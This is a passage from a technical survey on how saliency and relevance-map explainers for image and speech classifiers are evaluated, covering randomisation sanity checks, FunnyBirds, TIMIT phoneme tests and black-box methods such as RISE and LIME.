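*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one explainer's maps raised its result to match the best methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. Some of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of their maps. Song and colleagues advise reporting how smooth the maps are along with ROAR results, rather than abandoning ROAR.

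### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on the trained network at all. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and compared the map at each stage with the original. If the map hardly changes, it cannot help anyone find faults in what the network has learned.

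Gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed nearly the same even when all the weights were random. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The bird in one photograph remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the values' signs had changed. When the comparison included signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at once.

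The worked recogniser shows why the signs matter. Suppose the photograph also contains a patch of sky that affects neither learned feature. The Shapley values are 2 for the water, 1.5 each for the beak and feet, and 0 for the sky. If we replace the head's weights of 3 and 2 with 1 and −2, the Shapley values become −2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The rank correlation between the old and new values is 1 if we ignore the signs, because the four regions keep the same order, but −0.33 if we include them.

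In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, so it learned nothing general about how images relate to labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten 0 still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, which someone could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

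*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to judging explainers by how much their maps change. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on how their values vary together, which averages zero for independent noise. An explainer that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did well in these tests.

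The other objection is that some similarity between the relevance values before and after randomization is correct when only the upper layers get random weights, because the extractor below them is unchanged. If the extractor does not respond to the patch of sky, no head can make the sky matter, so a faithful explainer must give the sky 0 both times. An explainer can remove this similarity only by becoming less faithful. Binder and colleagues found that in a VGG16 with random upper layers, areas such as a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant, while the outlines of objects stayed prominent.

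They also compared the weight randomisation test with one that replaces image regions with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly in the randomisation test but clearly better than gradients and Integrated Gradients in the blurring test. Relying on only one of the tests could therefore lead to the opposite choice of explainer from relying on the other.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspected that the tasks were partly responsible for the earlier failure. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network's map may highlight the digit, which is also the part that determines the correct label. They therefore joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. Guided Backpropagation highlighted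 only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but both pictures when applied to a random one. The method had failed the earlier test but passed this one, although the evidence consists mainly of example maps.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on how one randomises the weights. Passing the test is therefore only a minimum requirement, and an explainer that fails it should be examined more closely. The test also needs access to the network's weights, even if the explainer doesn't.

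### Images with a known answer

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids both filling gaps and retraining the network by using computer-drawn birds. Each of its 50 artificial species has a different combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, out of 2,592 possible combinations. The program can redraw a bird without its beak, which leaves no gap to fill. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the network was trained on. For these training images, any species that has all the remaining parts counts as a correct answer.

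Hesse and colleagues measure a part's importance by how much the class logit falls when the part is missing. They add up an explainer's values over each part and measure how well these sums correlate with the drops in the logit. In another test, they use the list of species to work out which sets of parts are enough to identify a bird. For example, if only one species has a particular beak together with a particular tail, those two parts are enough. The parts an explainer marks as important should include every part in at least one such set.

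The correlation test treats occlusion results as the correct relevance values. For the worked recogniser, the drops are 3, 3 and 2 for beak, feet and water. Exact Shapley values of 1.5, 1.5 and 2 would have a correlation of −1 with them, the worst possible, even though they were calculated correctly. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified network in which each part acts separately. The images are a real improvement over grey patches, but the known answers still measure only how much the output drops when a part is removed.

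Planting a shortcut is a simpler way to get a known answer. The researcher adds a cue that gives away the label and checks whether the explainer marks it. The snow behind the wolves was a cue of this kind. But the researcher must first show that the network relies only on the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images whose backgrounds always matched the birds, and those networks could still recognise the birds on plain grey. For such a network, a map that marked both bird and background would be right, but a test that counted only the background as correct would penalise it.

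### Speech

In speech, the known answer can come from people who have marked when each sound occurs. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023, *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*) used TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which linguists marked the start and end of every phoneme, the smallest unit of speech sound. They applied an explainer to a phoneme recogniser's output for the same sentence spoken by 630 people, and checked whether it gave the most relevance to the part of the recording where the phoneme was spoken.

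They adapted LIME to this task. To explain the "d" in a transcription, they silence random segments of the recording, run the recogniser again, and fit the surrogate to a value of 1 if the "d" is still in place and 0 if it isn't. One variant, LIME-WS, silences only segments within a window that slides along the recording. LIME-TS does the same but cuts the sound into 70-millisecond slices, so it doesn't need the linguists' segments.

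| Correct segment is | LIME | LIME-WS | LIME-TS | Random order, for LIME-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ranked first | 40% | 49% | 86% | 3% |
| in the top three | 62% | 76% | 96% | 12% |
| in the top five | 67% | 83% | 97% | 16% |

All three are far better than chance, but ordinary LIME misses the correct segment in a third of cases even with five attempts. A method that works on photographs may therefore need adapting before it is useful for sound.

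The comparison favours LIME-TS to some extent, because nearly 40% of the marked phonemes extend over more than one slice, and Wu and colleagues count the explanation as correct if it finds any of those slices. But this cannot easily account for the whole gain. If LIME-TS were right every time on those phonemes and no better than LIME-WS on the rest, it would rank a correct slice first about 69% of the time, not 86%.

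It is less clear that the marked segment is the right answer, because the marks show when a person made the sound, not which part of the recording the recogniser used. A recogniser may identify a "d" partly from the vowel after it or from which phonemes usually follow one another. A faithful explainer would then mark the neighbouring sounds and score lower. Wu and colleagues chose phonemes because the problem is worse for whole words, which a recogniser may guess from the rest of the sentence.

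Their results also differ between male and female speakers. Ordinary LIME ranked the correct segment first for 42% of phonemes spoken by men and 35% of those spoken by women. About 70% of the speakers in the training data were men, so the recogniser may respond less clearly to women's voices. In that case, the gap reflects a weakness in both the recogniser and the explainer.

The same researchers had also explained whole transcriptions, in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023), by searching for a minimal set of audio frames that preserves the text. They applied this method to three recognisers, including Google's commercial service. Such a service is strictly a black box, so outside users cannot randomise its weights or retrain it and can only use tests that alter the input.

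### Black-box explainers compared with the rest

On deletion and insertion, explainers that see only outputs can match those that use a network's internals. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared both kinds on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet:

| Explainer | Access | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | outputs | 0.978, 0.61, 0.50 | 0.120, 0.124, 0.044 |
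| LIME | outputs | 0.807, 0.41, 0.34 | 0.388, 0.221, 0.051 |
| LRP | internals | 0.976, 0.56, 0.28 | 0.120, 0.127, 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | internals | 0.973, 0.50, 0.27 | 0.126, 0.148, 0.029 |
| SmoothGrad | internals | 0.979, 0.55, 0.34 | 0.135, 0.153, 0.033 |

RISE has the best or joint best value in four of the six columns, and LIME is far behind it on the digits. These two black-box methods often differ more from each other than RISE does from the methods with internal access. On ImageNet, the internal methods in the table do better on deletion and RISE does better on insertion, which fits the finding that spread-out maps score higher on insertion. The results vary widely from image to image, with standard deviations of up to 0.26.

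Newer search methods have a larger lead. On questions about objects in images, Gu and colleagues report an insertion area of 0.935 for TRACE combined with greedy search on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 0.775 for IGOS++, which uses gradients. The deletion areas were 0.367 for TRACE with greedy search and 0.754 for IGOS++. But the search selects masks that give the masked image a high score, which is almost exactly what the insertion test measures, so it should be expected to do well on that test.

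For photographs that ResNet-101 classified correctly, starting the greedy search from a TRACE mask slightly improved the insertion area, from 0.841 to 0.848, but slightly worsened the deletion area, from 0.130 to 0.142.

Deletion and insertion also share a weakness with RISE and the search methods, because they all depend on how a network responds to masked images. If the network treats black patches as evidence for "crossword puzzle", this affects both the map and the test. A recogniser's builder can also deliberately mislead explainers that rely on altered inputs, so an explainer's good results on other recognisers do not guarantee a correct map for one built to mislead it.

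Explainers still disagree with one another, even though their test results have improved. In addition to the low rank correlations that Sarpong and Commey cite, Wu and colleagues mention a breast cancer classifier for which three explainers highlighted different parts of the image, sometimes in the background outside the breast. In the MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had nearly equal deletion areas but noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion. Two maps with similar test results may therefore lead a doctor to look in different places.

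### Can people find faults with relevance maps?

None of these tests involves a person trying to find a fault in a recogniser. A controlled study would use a recogniser with a known fault, show one group its predictions with relevance maps and another group only the predictions, and compare how many people in each group found the fault. It should also include a recogniser without the fault, because maps might lead people to suspect faults that don't exist.

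Studies of whether people like the maps are weaker evidence that the maps are faithful to the network. Poolpol and colleagues cite work in which radiologists considered attention-based maps useful. But a radiologist can find a map useful because it marks the lesion, even if the network based its decision on something else. Poolpol and colleagues warn against confusing a medically plausible map with a faithful one. Hesse and colleagues point out that people cannot directly judge whether an explanation of a complex network is correct.

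Wong and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by testing sparse and dense heads, but their annotators saw pictures of learned features and their weights rather than maps of input relevance. The annotators also had to predict a decision, not find a fault.

Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments addressed faults more directly. Their wolf and husky study had no comparison group, so their study of two text classifiers is stronger. In that study, LIME gave better results than the greedy method, which is good evidence that the kind of explanation matters when the fault lies in a few recognisable words. Faults in images can be harder to see, because a map that highlights a bird does not show whether the network responded to its shape, colour or feather texture.
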